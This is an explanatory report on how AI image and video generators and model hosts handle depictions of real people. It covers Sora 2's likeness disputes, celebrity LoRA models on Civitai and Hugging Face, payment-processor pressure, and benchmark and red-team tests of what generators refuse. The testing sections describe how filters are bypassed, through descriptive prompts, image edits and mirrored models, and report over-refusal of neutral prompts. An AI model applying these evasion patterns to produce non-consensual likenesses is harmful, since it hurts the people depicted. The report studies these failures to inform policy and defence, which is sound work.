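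On 16 October, OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate announced that the company had paused Sora 2 depictions of him while it strengthened its safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, reported that his daughter Bernice King had called the use of his image demeaning. She rejected the free speech defence for many of the videos, writing that "they were foolishness". She argued that her father was not an elected official and his image was not in the public domain.

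OpenAI cited free speech in its defence, but also said that public figures and their families should ultimately control their likenesses. These principles conflict when a family objects to a video that makes a serious point. Little is lost by blocking foolish videos of King, but a critical film about a dead politician is a much harder case because the politician's heirs may have the strongest reason to stop it.

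Quiroz-Gutierrez found it unclear how OpenAI would distinguish historical figures from other public figures, or whether each family would have to opt out separately. OpenAI could have required permission from estates first, as it did from living people. That would have protected King from the start, but it would have ruled out videos of Napoleon, because nobody could give permission for him. As a compromise, OpenAI could have required permission only for people who died recently, such as Williams, but it did not announce a cut-off date.

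### Bryan Cranston and the joint statement

During the invite-only launch, users generated videos with the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of the television series *Breaking Bad*. The opt-in rule should have protected him, since he was alive and had not made a cameo. Cranston reported the videos to SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union.

On 20 October, SAG-AFTRA (2025) issued a joint statement with Cranston, OpenAI, the talent agencies UTA and CAA, and the Association of Talent Agents. OpenAI expressed regret for "these unintentional generations", said it had strengthened its safeguards against copying people who had not opted in, and promised to respond quickly to complaints. The signatories also backed the NO FAKES Act, a US bill against unauthorised digital copies of people. Cranston thanked OpenAI for its policy and for improving its safeguards.

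OpenAI did not explain what had gone wrong. One possible cause is that it treated actors and fictional characters differently. At launch, Sora could depict copyrighted characters unless their owners objected, but a character from a live-action series usually has an actor's face. It is nearly impossible for software to allow Walter White, Cranston's character in *Breaking Bad*, while blocking Cranston. This is a guess, and the filters may simply have failed to recognise him.

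The statement also included no figures on how well the new safeguards worked. Outsiders could judge them only by testing the app, and it would be hard to tell whether a failure was an occasional error or a sign that OpenAI wasn't enforcing the rule.

J.B. Branch, an advocate at Public Citizen, thought the fixes mainly helped celebrities. "That's all well and good if you're famous," he said, according to Fortune (2025). The written rule covered everyone, but Cranston had a union and an agency that could get OpenAI's attention, while an unknown person whose likeness appeared without consent would have had only the report button. However, this failure was less likely to affect unknown people, because Sora usually couldn't draw them from a name and OpenAI did not then allow uploads of their photographs. They were more at risk from people they had trusted with their cameos.

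The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent* accused OpenAI of putting launch hype ahead of strong safeguards and adding restrictions only after a backlash. This criticism fits the treatment of dead celebrities and copyrighted characters well, but it fits living people less well, because OpenAI published its restriction on depicting them on launch day, though it didn't enforce it reliably.

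### Was likeness opt-in from the start?

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI required people to opt in at launch. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* says OpenAI chose to let celebrities opt out at launch. MPR News describes the opt-in rule as a new policy that OpenAI announced after the protests. But according to the joint statement, OpenAI had required people to opt in "from the start".

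Documents from the time support the joint statement's account of the published rule. The system card of 30 September required "explicit opt-in consent" for cameos and blocked other real people. On the same day, CNBC (2025) reported that Sora needed approval before depicting individuals. Shortly after the launch, and more than two weeks before the joint statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, referred to "the opt-in model for likeness" in a blog post, *Sora update #1*.

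The rule OpenAI changed was the one on copyrighted characters. OpenAI had been telling studios and agencies that their copyrighted material might appear in Sora unless they opted out, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by CNBC. Users then made videos of characters, including one of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking drugs, and the Motion Picture Association complained about infringement. In his post, Altman promised the owners of characters more detailed control, similar to the rule for likeness, and a share of Sora's revenue. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* kept the two rules apart, but other reports mixed them up, probably because the same agencies were protesting about both, often in the same statements.

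| Who or what a video showed | Rule when Sora 2 launched | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Living people | Opt-in, through a cameo | October 2025: stronger safeguards; March 2026: users could upload photographs of people after attesting that they consented |
| Dead public figures | Not mentioned in the system card, but possible in practice | October 2025: estates could opt out |
| Copyrighted characters | Possible unless the owner opted out | October 2025: Altman promised control closer to opt-in |

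Accounts differ on what OpenAI told agencies privately before the launch. The Spokesman-Review cites two unnamed people who said that Sora would include actors unless they opted out. OpenAI disputed this and said it had always intended to give actors control. The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them* summarises a Hollywood Reporter article in which agents claimed that Altman had told some agencies that their clients would have to opt in and others that theirs would have to opt out. The agents called this "purposely misleading".

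Agents had reasons to portray OpenAI badly while they were negotiating with it, and some of the confusion may have been about characters here too. But CAA and UTA also opted their clients out of Sora in early October, which would have been strange if they were sure the app excluded everyone by default. Both agencies later signed the joint statement claiming that the rule had been opt-in from the start. This is only weak evidence against their earlier account, because OpenAI had by then given them the commitment they wanted.

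OpenAI's published rule for living people was opt-in throughout, but the company may have told some agencies otherwise. The published rule made little difference for Cranston at first, because he had to learn about the videos and complain, as he would have under an opt-out rule. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads SAG-AFTRA's staff, told NPR that rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material. That is a strong objection to opt-out rules, and it applies equally to opt-in rules that the vendor doesn't enforce.

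### Uploads return, and Sora closes

On 23 March 2026, OpenAI began accepting uploaded photographs of people if the user attested that those people had consented. It attributed the change to its continuing work on stronger safeguards and said it wanted to allow "more creative expression and connection". It had made much the same change to DALL·E 2 in September 2022.

OpenAI partly compensated for this weaker evidence of consent. It applied stricter content rules to videos made from photographs than to cameos, and stricter ones still if the photograph showed a child or someone who looked young. It also added a watermark whenever a user shared the result. This seems sensible, since someone who has recorded a cameo has agreed to much more than someone for whom another person has ticked a box. But unlike the owner of a cameo, the person in the photograph had no list of videos to inspect, and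 would have to come across the clip some other way.

OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April 2026 as the closing date for the Sora app and website, and 24 September as the end of developers' access. The app and website closed less than five weeks after the relaxation, which left little time to see how the looser rules worked.

Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus and save staff time and computing power. Sora used a lot of it when all the leading AI companies were short of processors, and OpenAI was prioritizing business products as competition from Anthropic and Google increased. The company's stated reasons did not include deepfakes. Its Sora researchers would continue to work on simulating the physical world for robotics. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI video and invest $1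 billion in OpenAI, but that deal ended before any money changed hands.

The cost of staying competitive also mattered. The Sora team had proposed a new model to make videos inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI decided not to pay for its training, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By then, Sora 2 Pro, the higher-quality version, ranked 19th on a text-to-video leaderboard, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google.

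The evidence that strict rules on real people caused Sora's decline is poor. The app reached a million downloads in less than five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), a note on a University of North Carolina law journal's website. Sora already required living people to opt in before users could depict them, though users could also generate dead celebrities and many copyrighted characters. By January, downloads had fallen by 45%. OpenAI had tightened its rules on characters and its safeguards for likeness by then, but the novelty had also worn off and rivals had better models, and any of these could have driven people away.

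Pressure to keep users may still have contributed to the March relaxation. OpenAI had already lost many of them, and videos of family and friends are an obvious way to draw people back. But OpenAI was about to close the product, so the change is unlikely to have been part of a determined attempt to win the market. Different teams may have made the two decisions, and the people who wrote the new upload rule may have known little about the closure.

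Google and xAI were two of the vendors ahead of Sora on the leaderboard. Their general written rules mainly ban listed harms and don't require the person depicted to record their consent beforehand. The leaderboard measures video quality, not what each model refuses, so it can't show whether looser rules helped the two companies. But a Sora user who switched to either company's products moved from a system that checked with the person depicted to one that mostly relies on the user.

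## What happens to real-person content in open-weight models and on the sites that host them?

OpenAI could shut Sora down because every video was generated on its own computers. Nobody can shut down an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion, because its users run their own copies. However strictly OpenAI or Google enforces a ban on depicting real people, someone with a good computer and some patience can make a similar picture with an open-weight model.

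That limit is also an argument for relaxing the rules. If forgers can always turn to a free model, a vendor that refuses mostly stops people like teachers and comedians, and may lose them as customers. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. Much of the disagreement is factual and depends on how easy free models are to use, how good their pictures are and how many people would bother to use them.

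### Add-on models of one person

On its own, an open-weight model can draw only people who appeared often in its training images. Small add-on files remove that restriction. The most common type, the LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adjusts a large model's output while leaving the model itself intact. If someone trains a LoRA on photographs of one person, the large model can then draw that person in whatever scene the user describes. Anyone who downloads the file can do the same without any photographs.

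Some LoRA makers used as few as 20 photographs, fewer than many people have on a public social media account. A LoRA can therefore make a private person as easy to depict as a celebrity.

### How many models, and of whom

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined Hugging Face and Civitai, two of the largest sites for sharing models. Hugging Face hosts AI models of every kind, while Civitai specialises in image models and the pictures people make with them. The study found 34,439 Civitai models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", four fifths of them LoRAs. These models had been downloaded about 14.9 million times since the site launched in November 2022.

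Uploaders' tags can be wrong, so the researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer model family from Black Forest Labs, using their names and descriptions. They left out models with few downloads. About 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted a woman. Models meant to depict an identifiable person made up about 18% of the Civitai sample but 4% of the Hugging Face sample.

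Not all the subjects were famous. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The researchers made no pictures with the models, for ethical reasons. Their figures don't show how many sexual images people produced, since a single download might lead to none or to thousands. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid the more explicit tag. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, and Google sells a rival closed generator, but the counts come from public listings.

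New "Celebrity" uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. The researchers think Flux's quality and ease of adaptation explain the jump. If so, people wanted more realistic pictures than older free models produced, and a vendor with a better generator still offers something they can't easily get by running a free model themselves.

### Rules that the hosts barely enforced

Hugging Face's policy prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people in it. But the researchers found almost 200 models of real people there in December 2024, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent. They concluded that the site probably acted mainly when someone complained.

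Civitai's looser rule prohibited showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context" and let people ask the site to remove their likeness. But the ban on suggestive content applied only to pictures displayed on the site, not to what a downloaded model could produce. Civitai did enforce its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors, since the researchers found no models designed to produce them.

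Civitai also let users pay each other to make models and pictures. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these paid requests, dating from October 2023 to January 2025. They confirmed that 323 were for a real person, and 289 of those were for a woman. Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, but users kept posting them. The site had a notice telling users that only work-safe pictures of the person were allowed, but it was missing from 10 of the 24 sexual requests.

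### Payment firms do what the rules did not

Civitai changed its rule on real-person content in 2025, when it risked losing its ability to take payments. A website that accepts cards needs a payment processor to move money from the customer's card to the seller's account. Processors have to follow the rules of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, and they publish lists of businesses they won't serve. They can drop a seller without proving that a picture is illegal, and the seller then can't take cards until another processor agrees to help.

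Payment processors, like vendors, don't always enforce their written rules. 404 Media reported that Stripe was doing business with Civitai even though Stripe's published policy excluded "adult content and services".

Under growing pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content in April 2025, stopped people from earning money from real-person content and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site had lost its card processor anyway. From 23 May, users could no longer buy Buzz, the site's currency, or start new memberships.

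On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site was removing all models and images of real people, whether famous or private. The ban covered even images with the mildest ratings, as well as fan art of characters played by a recognisable actor, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. Uploaders had a short time to retrieve their files. Civitai called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish that week. It did not name the partners.

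Civitai also cited the Take It Down Act, which became US law that week, and the EU's AI Act. But the US law targets intimate images, so it doesn't explain why Civitai removed non-sexual portraits. Pressure from payment companies explains the broad, hurried removals much better. Civitai had a reason to blame outsiders for an unpopular decision, but it did lose its payment processor, which supports its account.

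A blanket ban also makes more sense for a host than for a vendor. OpenAI can allow a cartoon of a senator and refuse a fake nude because it sees both the request and the result. Civitai sees only the model file people download, and the same file can produce either picture. Unless it can check consent, a host has to either allow all models of real people or ban them all. Civitai said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might eventually let it bring some of these models back.

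In July 2025 Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, said it was "temporarily" restricting pornography and depictions of celebrities because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025). These hosts tightened their rules under commercial pressure, despite competition from less strict sites.

### Where the removed models went

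Maiberg, a journalist at 404 Media, expected Civitai's ban on real-person content to significantly hamper the creation of non-consensual sexual images, "at least temporarily" (Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). But users had already begun organising to save the models. By July, they had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Kamachee and colleagues note that these models broke Hugging Face's existing rules, but some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

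In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosting sites for models advertised for harmful purposes, using data up to May 2026. On one of them, an archive with no published content policy, they found 8,318 such models. Of these, 997 had come from Civitai and were no longer available there, but people could still download them from the archive. The archive also received a very large batch of models from Civitai on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first round of new rules. These figures cover all kinds of harmful models, most of them sexual, not only those of real people.

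Across all eight sites, Wang and colleagues found 935 models for depicting real people. This count isn't comparable to the 34,439 on Civitai alone in 2024, because they searched for 99 keywords related to harmful uses and could easily have missed a model listed only under a person's name.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a study of the anonymous forum 4chan, offers weaker evidence that the trade moved. It found that posts mentioning tools for making sexual fakes peaked there in July and August 2025, and suggested that Civitai's ban might have pushed people to the forum. But its data begins on 9 June, after the ban, so there is no pre-ban level to compare with. One user complained in July that people now had to make celebrity add-ons privately and that he couldn't find the ones he wanted, which suggests the ban moved some of the activity and also made it harder.

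### The rules now

Seven of the eight sites have published policies, and Wang and colleagues found that all seven prohibit or restrict real people's likenesses. The only other harms that all seven restrict are hate and harassment, and intellectual property infringement. Several do not restrict realistic sexual content in general.

The makers of open-weight models have also tightened their terms. ConductAtlas' *Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy* records a ban on non-consensual intimate images. From 31 July 2025, Stability AI extended the ban to all sexually explicit output, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). Civitai responded by removing Stability AI's core models from its online generator. The terms therefore affected a company that ran the models as a service, though they hardly bind someone using a copy at home.

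| Host or maker | Rule on real people | Where it can be enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | No models or images of real people, even harmless ones | On its own site |
| Hugging Face | No content without the consent of the people shown | On its own site |
| Tensor.Art | Restricts depictions of real people | On its own site |
| Stability AI | No non-consensual intimate images and no sexually explicit output | Mainly at companies that offer its models as a service |

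Kamachee and colleagues compared ten popular open-weight video models and found that only five had licences mentioning non-consensual intimate images. One of those five, Stable Video Diffusion, prohibited them in two sections of its licence, yet it had the most search results of the ten models in the sexual Reddit communities the researchers checked. Those results include videos of invented people, but they suggest that a licence alone does little to discourage sexual use.

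### Why a vendor's refusal still matters

In response to the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, Kamachee and colleagues say that small obstacles stop many people, even if they don't stop everyone. They cite a finding that removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. They also note that many people who make sexual fakes are teenagers with little technical skill.

Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 forum posts asking someone else to generate an image, and only 62 received a reply containing one. Most people who couldn't make these pictures themselves apparently didn't get them there either. Although this community preferred tools that run on a home computer, Grok came up slightly more often than Stable Diffusion (1,295 mentions against 1,167). Mentions aren't the same as use, but they suggest that a free model did not make a permissive vendor irrelevant.

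*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 sexual fakes on a 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. Open-weight models dominated, and one of them, Wan, produced about two thirds of the videos. By comparison, Grok posted an estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days when X made editing easy, more than 70 times as many in less than a quarter of the time. However, the forum images were sexually explicit, whereas many of Grok's showed people in bikinis, and one board is only a small part of open-weight activity.

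Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the forum images depicted people who weren't celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier studies. Part of the difference is because one of the main sites in that earlier work allowed only images of celebrities. Even so, the finding means that many private people are already exposed to tools no vendor controls.

After Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, Kamachee and colleagues found only 186 sexual add-ons and variants for it on Civitai, against 37,075 for the first version. So a maker's choices can matter even after release. But users could keep the first version, and many later moved to the newer SDXL, which had 19,015 of them. The filter made one model much less useful for sexual images, but it may not have reduced the total by much.

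The argument for relaxing the rules is therefore strongest for pictures of politicians and actors, because a free model may already be able to draw them and satirists have good reason to depict them. It is much weaker for sexual edits of private people's photographs, because a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up if the app on his phone blocks the edit.

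## What do tests show the products actually refuse?

A vendor's policy page doesn't show whether its app will actually stop a teenager who tries to humiliate a classmate by editing their photo. Researchers test what generators block by sending them a list of requests and recording what comes back. They have mostly asked for celebrities and politicians, whose likenesses anyone can check, so the evidence is much better for famous people than for classmates.

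### Sony AI's benchmark

In March 2026 Hoag and colleagues tested 14 generators for Sony AI. They ran three open-weight models themselves and reached the other 11 through vendors' services for developers. They were studying intellectual property in general, so 46 of their 201 subjects were celebrities, such as Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and the Korean actor Park Bo-gum. The rest included comic characters, superheroes, video game characters and company logos.

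Each subject had nine prompts, which made 1,809 in total. Three of the nine named the subject, and the other six only described what the subject looked like. The researchers then calculated two rates for each generator:

- Refusal rate = refused prompts ÷ all prompts
- Occurrence rate = prompts that produced a recognisable subject ÷ all prompts

Refused prompts stay in the total, so every refusal also lowers the occurrence rate.

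The test produced tens of thousands of pictures, too many for people to inspect, so an AI model judged whether each one contained a recognisable celebrity, character or logo. To avoid biasing the model, the researchers did not tell it what the prompt had requested, so a picture of the wrong actor could count as recognisable. On 14,809 pictures that people had labelled, the model was right 68% of the time. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.71 out of 1. It raised false alarms more often than it missed things, so the occurrence rates may be too high, and a gap of a few points between two generators means little.

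This table shows the outcomes for nine of the 14 generators, as percentages of all prompts.

| Generator | Refused | Picture without a recognisable subject | Picture with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (open-weight) | 0 | 56 | 44 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (Stability AI's paid service) | 1 | 58 | 41 |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5 | 46 | 49 |
| Google Nano Banana | 11 | 44 | 45 |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11 | 71 | 18 |
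| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16 | 44 | 40 |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31 | 50 | 19 |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37 | 49 | 14 |
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50 | 33 | 17 |

None of the three open-weight models refused anything. Amazon's two models and Runway's one refused about 80% of the prompts that named a subject, including nearly every prompt that named a celebrity or a character. Most of the prompts they accepted were for logos.

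Amazon's strictness fits the argument that vendors selling to businesses prefer to keep real people out of generated images. But the researchers also reached Stability AI's models through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, so a business could use the same supplier to get either a generator that refused half of these prompts or one that refused about 1%. The refusal rate depended on which company made the model, even though Amazon sold access to both.

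### Why so few pictures looked like celebrities

Google's Imagen 3 and 4 refused more than 5% of prompts only when the subject was a superhero or villain. They almost always accepted requests for celebrities, which fits the permissive default described in Google's developer documentation.

Celebrities were the subjects least often recognisable, largely because of how the test was designed. Two thirds of the prompts contained no name, and a description that identifies a superhero rarely identifies an actor. Wonder Woman has a tiara and a lasso, but the description of the actor Daniel Craig mentioned a tall, lean man with short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw, which fits thousands of people. When prompts only described a celebrity, about 8% on average produced a recognisable likeness, compared with nearly half for superheroes. Hoag and colleagues also suggest that some vendors may have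 removed celebrities from the training data or altered famous faces in finished pictures.

The researchers published a gallery of 56 results for Craig, made from four prompts for each of the 14 generators. The generators refused seven times, produced a recognisable Craig 19 times, and returned someone else, or nobody recognisable, 30 times. Neither the refusal rate (one in eight) nor the share of results without a recognisable Craig (about two thirds) measures the vendors' rules, because half the prompts never named him, and a generator that can't reproduce his face would fail to show him even without a rule against it.

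DALL·E 3 and Nano Banana each refused 11% of all prompts, but DALL·E 3 produced a recognisable subject less than half as often. Some of the gap is probably because DALL·E 3 is an older model. OpenAI's rewriting of prompts to remove public figures' names, which doesn't count as a refusal, may explain more of it.

Prompts such as "A depiction of Daniel Craig" also don't place anyone in a false or embarrassing scene. A generator with a harm-based rule should accept them, so a low refusal rate may mean that the rule works as the vendor intended. The benchmark can detect a blanket ban, but it can't distinguish a vendor that enforces a harm-based rule well from one that enforces no rule.

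### Refusals that have nothing to do with likeness

Refusals can also be hard to interpret because vendors rarely explain them. Hoag and colleagues counted a refusal when a vendor's software returned an error code for filtered content. Nano Banana had no such code, so they used its "unknown" error instead, after checking by hand that it appeared for prompts other vendors had blocked. By that measure, it refused 39% of the short descriptions of celebrities and 34% of the longer ones, but only 4% of the prompts that listed keywords about the same people. This gap makes it unclear whether Google was protecting real people, since a filter for that purpose would presumably depend less on whether the description was in sentences.

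*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes, suggests that caution about race and religion also causes refusals. Google's newer Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2's share was 44.0% for prompts about race and 29.9% for prompts about religion. Some of the refused prompts were neutral, including one that asked for Persian people "described in terms of their social and cultural outlook", which did not involve a real person's likeness. Someone testing whether Gemini will draw an Iranian politician would therefore first need to check whether it will draw an ordinary Iranian, or they might mistake caution about ethnicity for a rule on public figures.

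### OpenAI's tests of its own products

Vendors can see which filter blocked a picture, so their own tests can avoid some of these problems. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, an AI grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. The generator produced 3,112 pictures, of which 685 were forbidden. The check on finished images alone caught 598 of those, the check on prompts caught 60 more, and the filters missed the other 27.

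In thinking mode, where the model reasons before drawing, 6.7% of the pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. OpenAI had trained this version to answer a bad request with an acceptable picture. But the filters missed a larger share of the forbidden pictures in thinking mode (58 of 464), so users would have seen one about equally often in both modes, a little under 1% of the time.

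In the Images 2.5 tests, requests were also changed more often than they were refused. In the catch-all category that includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, OpenAI found that 74.5% of attempts on the more precise model ended in a harmless picture. Filters blocked 23.9%, and the other 1.64% would have given the user a forbidden picture. In the separate political category, that figure was 0.35%. All the prompts were deliberate attempts to get forbidden pictures, so ordinary users would see far fewer of them.

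Such figures aren't directly comparable across system cards because they don't measure the same thing. The Images 2.0 card implies that 0.87% of that generator's test pictures were forbidden and not caught, while the Images 2.5 card gives 1.64% for the same generator. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, which could come from new prompts, a stricter grader or changed filters. Its comparison of Images 2.0 with 2.5 is fairer because it used the same test for both.

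Even a fair comparison of this kind can't show that a vendor has loosened its rules, because the vendor scores the results against its current policy. Suppose a vendor bans pictures of politicians, and 30 of 1,000 test requests for them get through, a failure rate of 3%. The vendor then lifts the ban, and all 1,000 requests succeed. None of those pictures violates the new policy, so the failure rate falls to zero, although users now get more than 30 times as many pictures of politicians.

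When OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 in 2023, it counted any picture of a public figure as a failure. After March 2025 it usually considered the same picture acceptable, so its scores from the two periods aren't directly comparable. To measure the effect of the change, OpenAI would have to run its 2023 prompts on a current model and count public figures as it did then. Its later system cards report no such test. The Images 2.5 scores may well reflect better filters, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI's rules on real people are as strict as they used to be.

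### What outsiders got when they asked for politicians

Outside testers choose their own definition of a bad result, so it stays the same when a vendor rewrites its policy. But they usually test far fewer prompts than vendors do.

The Tow Center's protest test of October 2025, in which ChatGPT depicted about half of 15 public figures, also covered five other image and video generators. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Grok accepted requests for all 15 and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift, but neither produced a recognisable likeness of Zohran Mamdani. Gemini depicted Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Swift and Andrew Cuomo. OpenAI's Sora app depicted real people only through cameos they had recorded.

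NewsGuard's December 2025 test of Nano Banana Pro used 30 prompts, nine of them about public figures. Chomnalez and Rubinson based each prompt on a different false claim that had recently spread online, five on each of six topics, and the generator illustrated all 30 on the first attempt. Nine requests about public figures are very few, since a generator that refused a quarter of such requests would still accept nine in a row about one time in 13. The full set of 30 is much stronger evidence that Google wasn't filtering for false news in general.

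NewsGuard then asked three generators for pictures of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with five politicians, including Trump, Emmanuel Macron and Benjamin Netanyahu. BSS's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds,' study says* (2026) reported that Grok Imagine produced convincing fakes of all five. NewsGuard published the study three weeks after X announced its limits on undressing real people. xAI's tighter rules evidently did not cover false pictures that contain no nudity but could ruin a politician's reputation.

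The products more often refuse to make sexualised pictures of celebrities. WIRED gave other chatbots the kind of prompt Grok users had been writing, asking for famous women in sexualised captivity scenes. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked the prompts, while Gemini rejected one but made a picture for another. WIRED tried too few prompts to show how often Gemini's filter fails.

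By August 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, had tried to use AI tools to fabricate evidence for common conspiracy theories about American elections. Lawrence Norden, who worked on the study, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that every tool had made at least "a decent number" of deceptive images or other media. He said the tools sometimes added real officials without being asked, which NewsGuard had also found with Nano Banana Pro. Norden gave no success rates in the interview, so the vendors can't be ranked from his account, but it makes it unlikely that any of them had solved the problem before the midterms.

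### The same vendor at different times

Repeated tests would best show whether a vendor has changed what it refuses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) came close to doing this in 2024. In March, CCDH (2024) ran 40 prompts about the US presidential election on four generators and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. The news site Verdict reported that Midjourney failed in 65% of its runs, while ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every prompt about candidates.

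The group later retested Midjourney and ChatGPT. TAG24's *AI tool creates deceptive Biden and Trump images* reports failure rates of 40% for Midjourney and about 3% for ChatGPT. CCDH's *Fake Image Factories II* reports that Midjourney's rate for Biden and Trump alone was 50%, although the company had promised to block pictures of both men before the election. By August, NewsGuard found that Midjourney was blocking them.

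| Generator | Earlier result | Later result | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | March 2024: failed in 65% of runs (CCDH) | August 2024: blocked all requests for Biden and Trump (Chomnalez and Rubinson) | Tightening |
| ChatGPT | March 2024: blocked all prompts about candidates (Verdict) | October 2025: depicted about half of 15 public figures (Columbia Journalism Review) | Relaxation |
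| Gemini | Before October 2025: among the strictest in the Tow Center's tests (Columbia Journalism Review) | December 2025: depicted public figures in nine of nine prompts (Chomnalez and Rubinson) | Relaxation |

The earlier and later tests in each row used different prompts, so the table is better evidence for the direction of each change than for its size. The ChatGPT row probably exaggerates the change, because CCDH asked for disinformation, which OpenAI would still want to refuse today, while the Tow Center asked for people at a protest, which is much milder. But OpenAI announced that it had relaxed its rules, and the Tow Center's result confirms that ChatGPT began to depict politicians.

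The Gemini row is more informative because Google announced no such change. The Tow Center had tested Gemini before, and Columbia Journalism Review linked the looser behaviour to Google's image release in October 2025. Nano Banana Pro came out in November, so the rule Google enforced had probably already loosened before NewsGuard tested that model.

Midjourney instead tightened its rules in 2024, an election year, after two rounds of bad publicity, so its test results depended heavily on the date. An auditor who tested it only in March would have called it the loosest of the four, while one who tested it only in August would have found a blanket ban on depicting the two most prominent politicians in America.

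### Edits to photographs

Most of these tests use text prompts, although uploaded photographs pose the greater danger to private people. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested image editing. They paired each of 660 pictures with nine instructions. Half the pictures were safe and half unsafe, and they covered 11 kinds of risk. Three instructions were neutral (such as improving the quality), three asked the generator to obscure something sensitive, and three asked for something harmful. The generators included a small version of OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's original Nano Banana.

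Google's model refused harmful instructions 87.1% of the time and OpenAI's 81.6%, and whether the picture was safe made almost no difference. When the instruction was neutral, the models refused to edit an unsafe picture less than a quarter of the time. The filters apparently responded much more to the words than to the photograph. That makes them poorly suited to protecting likenesses, because the harm often comes from the combination of the two.

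Yang and colleagues emphasise that OpenAI's model allowed 70.4% of edits to unsafe political pictures and Google's only 34.8%. Six of the nine instructions were harmless, so a generator that ignored the picture and refused only the harmful instructions would allow 66.7% of edits. OpenAI's figure is close to that, so it doesn't show that the model was careless. Google's model refused at least 48% of the harmless instructions for these pictures, possibly including requests to blur something out. Whether those refusals were right depends on whether a vendor should edit such pictures at all, which the researchers call debatable. The political pictures didn't necessarily show real people, and the study recorded only whether the generator returned an edit, without checking what was in it.

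Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, checked the finished pictures. They turned each harmful scene into a text request, an edit to one picture and a combination of two pictures, so only the form of the request varied. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced harmful pictures in 26.4% of the text requests, 29.0% of the edits and 34.8% of the combinations. Gemini 2.5's rates were 44.0%, 51.6% and 43.5%. Both models produced harmful pictures more often from edits than from text, but only GPT-5 did so from combinations. The scenes included false endorsements and public figures in invented events, along with gore, hate and forged documents. The averages don't separate out real people, so they support only the general point that vendors find edits harder to police than text.

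None of these studies measures how often a generator will produce humiliating pictures of a particular private person, because testing this on real photographs would mean making the pictures that the rules are meant to prevent. *VETO* (2026), a study of how to protect photographs from AI editing, used invented faces for its defamation cases to avoid involving real individuals. Invented faces are a fair substitute for testing rules that ban a kind of edit whoever is in the picture, such as undressing someone, but they can't show whether a generator will edit someone's picture without their consent, because an invented person can't give or withhold it. For private people, the best evidence of what a product allows therefore still comes from what users did with it, as in the counts of Grok's public posts.

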